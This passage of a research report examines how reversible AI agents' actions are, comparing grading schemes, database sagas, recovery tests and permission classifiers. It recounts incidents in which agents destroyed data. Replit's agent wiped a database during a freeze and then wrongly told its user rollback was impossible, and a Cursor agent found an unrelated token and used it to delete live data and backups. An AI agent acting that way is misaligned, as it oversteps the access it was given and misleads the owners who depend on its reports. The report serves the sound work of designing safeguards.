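| A11, change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12, delegate | Creating another agent or giving it credentials | Amplifying |

Although Hsu and colleagues call reversibility the organizing variable, the order of the grades also reflects the actions' consequences. Blocking a card comes after notifying a customer, even though it is easier to undo. The grade for delegation marks an increase in what the agent, or another agent acting for it, can do next, and doesn't describe reversibility.

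The classes are broad because they serve as permissions. A bank lists the classes an agent may and may not use, then checks both lists against the agent's actual access rights. For instance, it could let a fraud agent block cards but not move funds. Several agents could together do something that none of them is allowed to do alone, for example if one retrieves account data, another prepares a transfer and a third submits it. Hsu et al. would therefore also record the combined action.

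None of the twelve classes is specifically for deletion. Removing a customer's only case file would presumably count as an internal write, which is graded "reversible." Reading has no grade because the proposal does not cover data leaks, so an agent that reads confidential files looks safer under this scheme than it may be in practice. These omissions would matter a great deal on the research group's server, but they matter less at a bank that already keeps protected records and controls access to them.

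### Compensation and database sagas

Compensation comes from database research. A database transaction is a group of changes that the system either completes in full or discards. The system usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours holds up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>*n*</sub>, and pairing each with a compensating transaction C that cancels its effect. The system then guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence, which they call a saga, or run

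T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>*j*</sub>, C<sub>*j*</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>,

which compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Compensation need not restore the earlier state, and sometimes it shouldn't, because doing so would destroy later work, meaning legitimate changes that other people made after the action. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a flight with 40 reservations. A saga adds one, and three other customers book before the saga fails. Writing the old count of 40 back into the database would erase the three later bookings. The compensating transaction instead subtracts one from 44, leaving 43.

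Releasing the locks early lets other people act on a step that the saga later cancels. A customer who found the flight full may have booked with another airline, and canceling the reservation won't bring that customer back.

Garcia-Molina and Salem recognized that some actions are harder to compensate for than others. They suggest following a mistaken letter with one that explains the problem, and a mistaken check with a request that the bank stop payment. They concede that a transaction that fires a missile may be impossible to undo. If the code for a cancellation contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor undo it, so they propose either using a backup version of the code or having a programmer repair it. If the remaining steps will eventually succeed, the system can complete them instead of compensating. For an agent that has moved half of a database, finishing the move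 may be safer than reversing it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to groups of language-model agents. Its worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The agents book a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a return flight, and each booking has a matching cancellation. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight in that order, subject to each company's fees and rules, then replans the affected part of the trip.

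A language model may lose track of earlier steps during a long run, a problem the original sagas didn't have. The system therefore keeps a record outside the model's context of booking references, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on which others. Without the booking reference, an agent may be unable to cancel even a refundable hotel room. But Chang and Geng tested the approach on planning problems, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. In that test, compensation meant canceling entries in a schedule, which is much easier than getting money back from an airline.

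### Deletions

How hard a deletion is to undo depends mainly on whether another copy exists. The interviews have no other copy, so deleting them is R4. The reports can be recovered from the nightly copy, but only as they were last night. If a colleague spent the morning rewriting one, deleting the folder at noon permanently destroys that work. That deletion is also R4, because the effect that is hardest to undo decides the class. A backup justifies a lower class only if somebody has checked what it contains.

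Backups and trash bins keep files only for a limited time, so a deletion can move from R1 to R4 without any further action. An agent that knows a copy exists still needs to know how long it will last, especially if the owner is away and won't notice the loss for a month.

An agent's operator can make a deletion easier to undo by saving a copy first. *Parallax* (2026), a design for securing agents, requires the system to save enough for a rollback before any destructive or irreversible action. The paper concludes that nothing within the system's own control is then truly irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi permit a lower class for an action if the system confirms the copy before the call runs. The operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class.

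If the server is full, a backup of the interviews on the same disk takes up the space that deleting them was supposed to free, so the agent would have to compress the backup or send it to another machine. Sometimes the person asking wants the deletion to be permanent. If an interviewee withdraws consent and the agent keeps a backup of the recording, the deletion is easy to undo but the agent hasn't done what the interviewee asked.

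### Messages

A draft is easy to undo because nobody has received it. Hsu and colleagues grade drafts as fully reversible and external communication as hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi go further and place any intended delivery to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction.

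The disagreement mostly comes from what the message contained. If the agent tells a supplier that a meeting is on Tuesday when it's on Wednesday, a prompt correction repairs nearly all of the damage. If it sends the supplier an interviewee's name and medical history, it can apologize or ask for deletion in a second email, but it can't make the supplier forget. The harm in a disclosure usually comes from true information, so there is nothing to correct.

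The number and identity of the recipients matter too. In a scenario about writing a report, Zhai and colleagues class sending a draft to reviewers as compensable and publishing it as irreversible. The agent can send a replacement to three known reviewers, but it has no list of everyone who read or copied a public page. A message to a colleague is easier to put right than one to a stranger, but it can still disclose something the colleague wasn't supposed to see.

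Agents can also disclose information without using a mail tool. A request to fetch a web page goes to whoever runs the website, and the address in the request can contain text from a private file. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's program therefore assigns R4 to any later call that could send data outside, unless the operator has approved every destination. A web request that would be R0 at the start of a run may thus be R4 later.

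### Payments

A payment becomes harder to undo as it moves from an instruction to a completed transfer. Canceling the instruction may cost nothing before the bank releases the money. A purchase with a guaranteed refund is compensable while the refund period lasts. Zhai and colleagues treat a transaction as irreversible once it has settled, meaning that the transfer is final. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues separate trades within a cancellation window from wire releases and settlement.

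After a payment settles, the recipient may still agree to return the money, but the payer can't compel this through the payment system. Relying on the recipient's agreement is therefore a weaker form of recovery than having a right to cancel. R3 is a reasonable label if the storage supplier normally grants late refunds after a phone call, but R4 is more realistic if the agent has wired the equipment budget to a fraudster.

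A refund policy also doesn't establish that the cost is bounded, which R2 requires. A fixed $20 fee is knowable in advance. If the agent buys shares, it can sell them again, but the loss depends on the price when it sells. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a nominal refund doesn't prove that every consequence is bounded.

### Settings

The three schemes differ most on settings, which look like the easiest actions to undo. Zhai and colleagues treat turning a setting on as reversible because the agent can turn it off. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access or availability in R3, and Hsu and colleagues grade permission changes as irreversible and risk-amplifying.

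The schemes track different things. If the state includes only the value of the setting, changing it back restores the state exactly. But if the agent makes the interviews folder public for ten minutes and then makes it private again, anyone who downloaded a recording in that time still has it, even though the setting has its old value. For settings that control access or availability, how long the change lasted can matter as much as whether it can be switched back.

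Credentials are harder to restore than ordinary settings. After the agent revokes a key, the administrator can usually issue a new one, but every program that used the old key needs the replacement. A backup job that the administrator forgets to update may keep failing for weeks. If the agent has revoked the only key that can issue others, the people who would normally undo the change can no longer log in.

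Over time, people also come to depend on the new setting. Suppose the agent changes the folder where the server stores new reports, and a colleague then writes a program that reads from the new folder. Changing the setting back would break the colleague's program. The agent could have safely undone the change on the first day, but a week later it would first need to find out who relies on the new folder.

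Some settings change whether other actions can be undone. For example, deleting a new report is permanent while the nightly copy is off. This supports Hsu and colleagues' practice of marking some actions as amplifying, because a label that covers only the setting itself would leave out this effect.

### Whether compensation counts as reversal

Chang and Geng describe a successfully compensated run as a return to the original state, but in their travel example this is only approximately true. If canceling three bookings costs $400, the traveler has $4,600 left for the new plan and may no longer be able to afford the same trip. Zhai and colleagues distinguish compensation from exact reversal, and their ratio counts only tools that have no effect or an exact inverse.

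Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, treat the matter as one of degree. Their program scores a tool call from 0 to 1 before an agent can run it, using recovery rules that a person has written for each tool. An exact inverse scores *w*, the person's confidence in the rule, and an inverse that works only under a stated condition scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A compensation scores

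*w*(1 − *l*),

where *l* is the share of value that the person judges to be lost. Actions that use something up for good, or that have an effect on an outside system, score 0. The score for a sequence is that of its weakest step, and in the main tests the program blocked anything below 0.80. With full confidence in the rule, a compensation that loses 10 percent of the value scores 0.9 and passes, while one that loses 30 percent scores 0.7 and does not.

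The score makes the tolerance for loss explicit, but it uses only the lowest-scoring step, so it ignores accumulated losses. Ten cancellations that each lose 10 percent still score 0.9, even though the customer pays ten fees. A strict threshold may also make the task harder to complete. In simulated customer service, the average task score rose for four of six models on airline requests and fell for five of six on retail requests. Kang and colleagues caution that the task score doesn't directly measure how much harm the program prevented.

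In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the party on whose behalf they judge recovery decides whether to accept a substitute, but the loss may fall on someone else. If the agent orders equipment and then cancels, the research group may be content with its refund while a small supplier has already turned away another buyer. Compensation can reasonably count as reversal for the group, which accepted the terms, but not for the supplier.

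### Whether a notification counts as disclosure

Many actions in shared software also send a message. If the agent closes a support ticket, for instance, the software may email everyone who follows it. Reopening the ticket restores its status but doesn't recall the emails.

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish these incidental notifications from messages whose purpose is to deliver content. They class an intended delivery to outsiders as R4, but they class a change that happens to trigger a notification by how recoverable the change is. This distinction is useful in practice because if every possible notification counted as disclosure, closing a ticket could get the same class as publishing the interviews, and people would soon learn to approve R4 requests without reading them.

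But the convention is hard to reconcile with the requirement that no outsider has seen the changed state. A customer who receives an automatic email has seen it, whatever the agent intended. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels, some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about outside observation, and Waghmare and Sufi say the boundary needs clearer guidance.

Whether a notification counts as a disclosure is better judged by its content than by the agent's intention, because the recipient learns the same thing either way. An email that says only "ticket closed" reveals little, and a follow-up can correct it if the agent closed the wrong ticket. But if the software automatically includes the full text of the ticket, and that text contains an interviewee's medical history, sending it to an outsider is a disclosure even though the agent only meant to close the ticket.

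## Whether recovery works in tests and after real deletions

A recovery class is a prediction about what will happen when someone tries to undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these predictions on text files, Git, SQLite and web browsers by taking actions and then trying to undo them. They chose cases to test particular claims, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often.

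### Restoring a file after a colleague has edited it

Each file test began with an edit an agent might make to a document. Waghmare and Sufi used four versions of the document, with different characters and line endings, and put each through four situations: nobody touched the file after the agent's edit, a colleague changed a separate paragraph, a colleague changed the same line, or the attempt to save a copy beforehand failed. They tried three recovery methods on every combination, for a total of 48 runs.

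A whole-copy restore puts back the file saved before the agent's edit. A guarded restore does so only if the file hasn't changed since that edit. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove the agent's changes while keeping everyone else's.

| After the agent's edit | Whole-copy restore | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
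| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone and defers to a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone and defers to a person | Leaves the file alone and defers to a person |

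All four versions of the document gave the same results. In the 12 runs where the copy failed, the system treated the edit as irreversible (R4) and didn't make it.

Restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work in all eight runs that contained any. The restored file was identical to the original, so an administrator who checked only for a match would have considered the recovery perfect.

A merge can also go wrong because it combines text without checking its meaning. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the number of interviews in a report from 40 to 14, and a colleague then writes in another paragraph that 14 is too few for a statistical test. The merge would restore 40 and keep the colleague's sentence, which would no longer make sense. Waghmare and Sufi also made the edits one after another, so their tests don't cover what happens if a colleague saves the file during the recovery.

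### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

The Git and SQLite tests covered six tools in 16 situations, with two sample texts per situation, for a total of 32 runs. Repeating all 32 runs gave identical results.

In Git, a saved version of a project is called a commit. The documented way to undo one is a soft reset, which moves the history back by one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked after an ordinary commit but failed in both runs where the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps markers that record what it is joining. The commit cleared these markers and the soft reset didn't restore them, even though the files, the latest commit and the list of changes waiting for the next commit all matched the earlier state. The next commit would then be an ordinary one, and the history would no longer show the merge.

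Moving back by one commit is also risky when other people are working on the project. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on the disk, so the work still existed. A check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this mistake by blocking the undo.

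In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had just created usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, deleting it left behind the empty internal table mentioned earlier. The result was worse when a colleague had added a row to the new table before the undo, because deleting the table erased that row too. In both runs, the database then matched its original state exactly.

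The tool for changing existing rows made each change permanent before it returned, so SQLite's usual rollback command had nothing to undo. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value first and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked even when a colleague had since changed a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the method left the colleague's change in place.

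### Later work as a separate test

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery check should measure both whether the mistaken effect is gone and whether legitimate later changes are still there. Checking only for a match with the original state can give the wrong answer in either direction. Deleting the new table matched the original state but lost a row. Reversing the agent's update after a colleague had changed another row was the right result, even though it did not match the original state. If the state description covers the colleague's later changes, a perfect match with the starting state means that those changes are gone.

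A better target is the inaction baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. It gives the right answer for the flight in Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, where the three later bookings should survive. It doesn't settle the case of the colleague's row, because without the agent's table the row would have had nowhere to go. Somebody has to ask the colleague whether to keep the table or move the row. Deferring to a person is therefore reasonable in such cases, although it leaves the agent's change in place in the meantime.

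### Drafts in a closed browser tab

An agent using a browser can lose somebody's work without deleting a file, for example by closing a tab that holds a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed two sample drafts into a local test page, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back. They varied how the page saved the draft and ran every case twice. They made the same comparison in Firefox, Safari and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based.

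| How the page kept the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Restoring the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Restoring the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved for that tab's session only | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
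| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

After the same tool call, these routes therefore recovered all, some or none of the text, depending on the browser, the page and the route used. Restarting Chromium or Firefox brought back the full draft only if the page had saved it after every change and the user kept the same browser profile. With a separate profile, which an operator might use to keep an agent's browsing apart from a person's, all the tested drafts came back empty.

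The results show why a single class for "close tab" is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts closing the browser in R3, but Sufi rated it R4 on review. The results don't show that Safari itself is worse, because the browsers ran under different conditions. An empty box doesn't prove that no specialist could recover the text.

### Replit: an agent that wrongly ruled out a rollback

In these experiments, the researchers knew whether they had saved a copy and where it was. After a real deletion, the people affected often don't know whether a copy exists, and the agent may not have that information either.

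In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any change to the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

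The accounts of the wrong advice and the successful rollback come from Lemkin's own posts, which The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes at length. The deletion is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged it. Masad also said the company had backups, as California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports.

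An agent that wrongly rules out recovery can turn a temporary loss into a lasting one. An owner who believes it may discard the broken project or start re-entering the records by hand. If the owner later learns that a rollback is possible, the rollback may erase those new entries. According to Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also removed subsequent edits, database changes and the record of the conversation with the agent. Such a rollback is a whole-copy restore, like the one in the file tests, but of an entire project.

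Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore a development database to a checkpoint and a live database to a chosen moment within a limited period. That period is seven days on one of Replit's cheaper plans.

### Backups that disappeared with the database

Alexey Grigorev made the opposite mistake and relied on backups that turned out to be missing. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which the engineer published as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code destroyed the systems behind an online course platform in February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began creating duplicates of services that already existed. While the agent was removing the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive from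 the old computer for comparison. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current list with an older one that included the live platform. The agent then ran the command that deletes everything on the list.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with all the database's automatic snapshots. According to Amazon's log, a backup had run at 2 a.m. that morning, but Grigorev couldn't open it. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. This account comes from Grigorev's own post, which Fortune (2026) also draws on for a shorter version.

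Grigorev couldn't recover the database but Amazon could, and neither knew this until somebody looked. He has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it. The query is a sensible check because a log entry shows only that a backup job ran, not that the backup can be restored.

The PocketOS deletion two months later followed a similar course. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, reports that the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with a login. To fix the problem, the agent searched for an access token that would let it delete a storage volume, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created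 the token to manage web addresses, but it also carried permission to delete anything in the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, and the backups were deleted with it.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. Crane restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people arrived to collect cars that the system no longer showed as reserved.

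Railway recovered the database. In the company's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the restoration. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, but he doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

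PocketOS had by then been running on the old backup, so any new car rental bookings would have been in that database, and the previous three months of data in the recovered one. Replacing the old copy with the recovered one would have erased the new bookings, so somebody had to combine the two. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data but doesn't explain how this was done. The colleague's later edit in the file tests creates the same problem.

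Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on the route the agent took, much as recovering the browser drafts depended on how the user reopened the tab. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API that the agent called deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. These delays protect against one careless call, but the agent still held a token that could delete both the data and the backups. It would be safer to keep at least one copy that the agent's token can't delete.

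Recovery can also eliminate other recovery options. According to Railway's instructions, restoring a backup removes any newer backups, although the replaced volume remains. An administrator who wants to test an old backup first should therefore copy the newer ones elsewhere before restoring it.

The provider can't always help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery after a command inside a database destroyed a business's bookings, customer details and financial records. Nobody in the thread mentions an agent. According to the accepted reply, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, but this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Unlike in the earlier volume deletion, the provider had no copy of the data. The user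 had saved the remaining database files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's internal log.

These rescues make it harder for researchers to judge an agent by outcomes. The PocketOS agent would have made the same tool calls if Railway had had no other copy of the data. Grading the agent by what Railway later recovered would give it credit for someone else's precautions.

### Home folders deleted by GPT-5.6

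Cloud providers were able to help Grigorev and Crane because the providers had kept their own copies of the data. When an agent deletes files from a personal computer, there may be nobody else who has a copy.

In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted an entire live database (it-daily, *Directory Change Triggered Failure*). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's programming agent Codex, confirmed that the company had investigated a handful of such reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly occurred when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files a program can reach.

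$HOME is a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point it to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real folder by mistake. This could happen, for instance, if the change applied to one command but not to the separate deletion command. A reviewer who considered only what the model meant to delete would have thought the cleanup was harmless.

Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's report better than Lemos's, since a live database isn't usually kept in somebody's personal folder, though "most commonly" leaves room for other causes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the two developers' files as irreversibly deleted and notes that OpenAI had documented similar behavior before the release. But the extent of the permanent loss is uncertain, because the complaints came soon after the events, each claim about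 what disappeared rests on one person's word, and Crane's equally confident account of what was gone turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI later changed Codex to check the target before running a deletion, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). The change may protect future users, but it can't restore files already deleted.

A student's post in an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, better shows what recovery involves without a provider. The student had asked an earlier model to delete unnecessary files from one project, and it began deleting the contents of the whole drive, about 700 gigabytes in all. The student repaired the operating system and planned to try file-recovery software once an external drive arrived. Such software can sometimes find deleted files because many disks keep the contents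 until new data overwrites them. Repairing an operating system writes new files to the disk, so the repair may have reduced the chance of recovering the old ones.

### A television edit that people deleted

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, points out that the report relied on unnamed sources. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) relayed the newspaper's claims that nobody could restore the project and that hundreds of days of work were lost, but noted that AI's role was disputed.

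The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports this finding and a statement by TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, that a backup had failed. TV4 was investigating its own production, but its account comes from a named official, and the original claim that an agent was responsible has no comparable support. The case should therefore be classified as a backup failure rather than a destructive act by an agent.

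The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the series again, but the premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. Lindqvist described the problem as one of lost time. In the terms used for agents' actions, the new edit is compensation, because TV4 will get a series it can broadcast but not the one its editors had finished.

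## Four ways of labelling an action as irreversible

The best test of whether an action is reversible is to take it and then try to undo it, but nobody can do this for every tool call a busy agent makes. Labels therefore come from four easier methods. The supplier of a tool can declare what it does, an analyst can write rules for it, a language model can judge each call, or a program can search for a way to undo the call. Researchers have mostly checked these labels against one another and much less often against the results of real recovery attempts.

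### Flags set by the tool's supplier

Besides the destructive flag, the Model Context Protocol lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only, if it changes nothing, or open-world, if it interacts with outside systems such as the web. Any flag the supplier leaves out defaults to the riskier value. The flags are only hints, and client programs are not supposed to rely on them unless they come from a trusted supplier.

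Waghmare and Sufi converted the flags into their five recovery classes as follows:

1. If the tool is read-only, label it R0 (no effect).
2. Otherwise, if it is open-world, label it R4 (irreversible).
3. Otherwise, if it is destructive, label it R3 (hard to recover).
4. Otherwise, label it R1 (restorable).

They compared the results with a registry of 536 tools, whose labels they had drafted with AI assistance. The two labels differed for 118 (about 25 percent) of the 481 tools for which they found comparable flags.

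| Class in the registry | Tools compared | Same class from the flags | Higher class from the flags | Lower class from the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 | 23 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 | 19 | 2 |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 | 0 | 25 |

The overall agreement of 75 percent is misleadingly high because most of it comes from tools that only read. The labels match for 92 percent of the tools that the registry puts in R0, but only 47 percent of the others.

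Most of the differences come from the open-world check, which put 81 tools in R4 that the registry puts in a lower class. A tool can reach an outside system without doing anything permanent there. For example, buying refundable storage is R2, but the flags make it R4 because it involves an outside supplier. No combination of flags produces R2, so the flags gave a different class for all 13 compensable tools.

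These differences would affect how often an agent has to ask permission. Suppose a client program asks a person to approve anything in R2 or above. If it used the flags instead of the registry, it would ask about 41 additional tools but no longer ask about 20 others. The 20 are more worrying, since the registry puts 14 of them in R4. But the registry's labels are drafts, so some of these differences may come from mistakes in the registry.

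### Steps that change something and steps that don't

A simpler label records only whether a step changes the environment. Anthropic uses it as a first filter in Claude Code's permission system, which automatically allows a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reading and search tools. A model decides whether to block actions that the allow rules don't cover.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, tested how much this distinction matters for completing a task. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with airline bookings or retail orders. Each task has a reference solution. They called steps that change the environment mutating, counted them in each run, and calculated

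*d*<sub>mut</sub> = |*M*(run) − *M*(reference)|,

where *M* is the number of mutating steps. They did the same for the other steps, then used logistic regression to estimate how each additional mismatch multiplies the odds of success.

| Model | Airline, mutating steps | Airline, other steps | Retail, mutating steps | Retail, other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
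| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 has an 80 percent chance of completing an airline task, or odds of 4 to 1. One mismatch in the number of mutating steps multiplies the odds by 0.04, which lowers the chance to about 14 percent, while one mismatch in the other steps lowers it only to about 76 percent.

The contrast arises partly because τ-bench grades runs largely by whether the database ends up in the expected state. An unnecessary lookup doesn't change the database, while an unnecessary cancellation usually leaves it in the wrong state. The measure also counts steps without checking their targets, so an agent that cancels the wrong reservation instead of the right one has a mismatch of 0. Cuadron and colleagues checked the tasks by hand and found that some reference solutions were wrong.

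They still had good reason to concentrate safeguards on mutating steps. These made up only 14 to 18 percent of all steps, so asking the user to confirm each one interrupts roughly one step in six. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking succeeded 58.0 percent of the time without safeguards. Trimming old material from the model's context raised this to 68.7 percent when combined with asking for confirmation, and to 68.0 percent when combined with reminding the model of the rules before each change. Using all three raised success to 78.7 percent. On the retail tasks, however, using both confirmations and reminders did slightly worse than using either alone.

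Splitting actions into reading and mutating is a crude way to label irreversibility. It classes both compressing the logs and deleting the interviews as mutating, and a web request that discloses private data looks like reading.

### Rules that depend on a call's arguments

The same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on its arguments, the details an agent fills in when calling it. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, therefore assigns risk to the call rather than to the tool's name. A deletion limited by a filter can get a lower risk tier than one that deletes everything.

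Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels actions using rules. Every tool starts with a class based on the broadest effect it could have. For each call, the program goes through the tool's rules in order and applies the first one that matches the call's arguments. If none matches, the call keeps the tool's starting class. A tool missing from the registry gets R4 unless it has flags from a trusted supplier.

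A file-editing tool, for instance, may have an option to preview a change without saving it, and a rule can assign a lower class to calls that use this option. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that such rules identify a specific safe form, because the absence of an alarming word is weak evidence that a call is safe. For example, a database command beginning with SELECT normally retrieves data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

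The program assigned the expected class in all 738 checks that Waghmare and Sufi ran. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules the program uses, so the perfect score shows only that it follows those rules and doesn't test whether they are right.

Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels. AI proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi approved 139 in batches. Another nine came from a more interactive discussion, and Sufi left the other two tools unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

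This is a match rate of 51 percent. It doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because that would require a correct answer for each tool and the review supplied only another opinion. That opinion wasn't independent, since Sufi had helped write the paper and saw the AI's suggestions before deciding. In at least one case the AI was wrong. It rated a browser's search tool R0 and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

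The sample was also deliberately unrepresentative. It included every R1 and R2 tool to give the rarer classes enough attention, and R0 tools made up only 23 percent of it, compared with 62 percent of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match rate of about 74 percent, though this would still measure agreement rather than accuracy.

Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Of the other 30 R1 tools, Sufi moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The R1 claim that somebody can restore the exact earlier state therefore held up worst, which fits the failed attempt to undo a merge in Git. An operator who adopts the registry should check the R1 labels first, because an agent may make R1 changes without asking.

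### Asking a language model

Writing rules for every tool is slow, and many companies have private tools that no public registry covers. A language model can immediately estimate whether an unfamiliar tool call is irreversible.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies this method to a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Claude judged each call from the call itself and the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Only 0.8 percent of the calls, about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

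Zhai and colleagues class such an email as compensable, but Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4. If a large share of the 8,000 calls were emails, switching schemes would change the estimate considerably.

The figure is also a share of calls, not of tools or runs. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21 percent of the tools are R4, but agents read files far more often than they send emails or delete things. A small share of calls can still affect many runs. If irreversible calls occurred independently at a rate of 0.8 percent, a run of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the chance for most runs and raise it for a few. Anthropic notes that long jobs with many repeated edits are overrepresented in the sample, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls.

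Anthropic could not link separate customer requests into complete sessions, so Claude judged each call without knowing what the agent did later. This can make an action look safer than it was. Suppose an agent deletes the nightly copy of the reports while the originals are still on the server, then deletes the originals an hour later. Judged alone, the first deletion destroys nothing that isn't available elsewhere, but the two together destroy the reports. Claude and Anthropic also could not see what happened inside customers' systems. A call to an email tool might have sent the message or only queued it for an employee to check.

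Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Counting simulated actions makes the estimate too high and overlooking combinations of calls makes it too low, but nobody can tell from the sample which error is larger.

Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the customers' calls, so they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could. They found that on a different label, whether a human was involved, Claude was nearly always right when it answered no but sometimes answered yes when nobody was involved, so they treat their figures for human involvement as upper limits.

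Giving the model more information can help. Cursor built a model-based classifier to review the actions of its programming agent. Whether a command that runs a script is safe may depend on what the script contains, so the classifier can open files and search the project before it decides. A classifier that works only from stored records of calls cannot do this.

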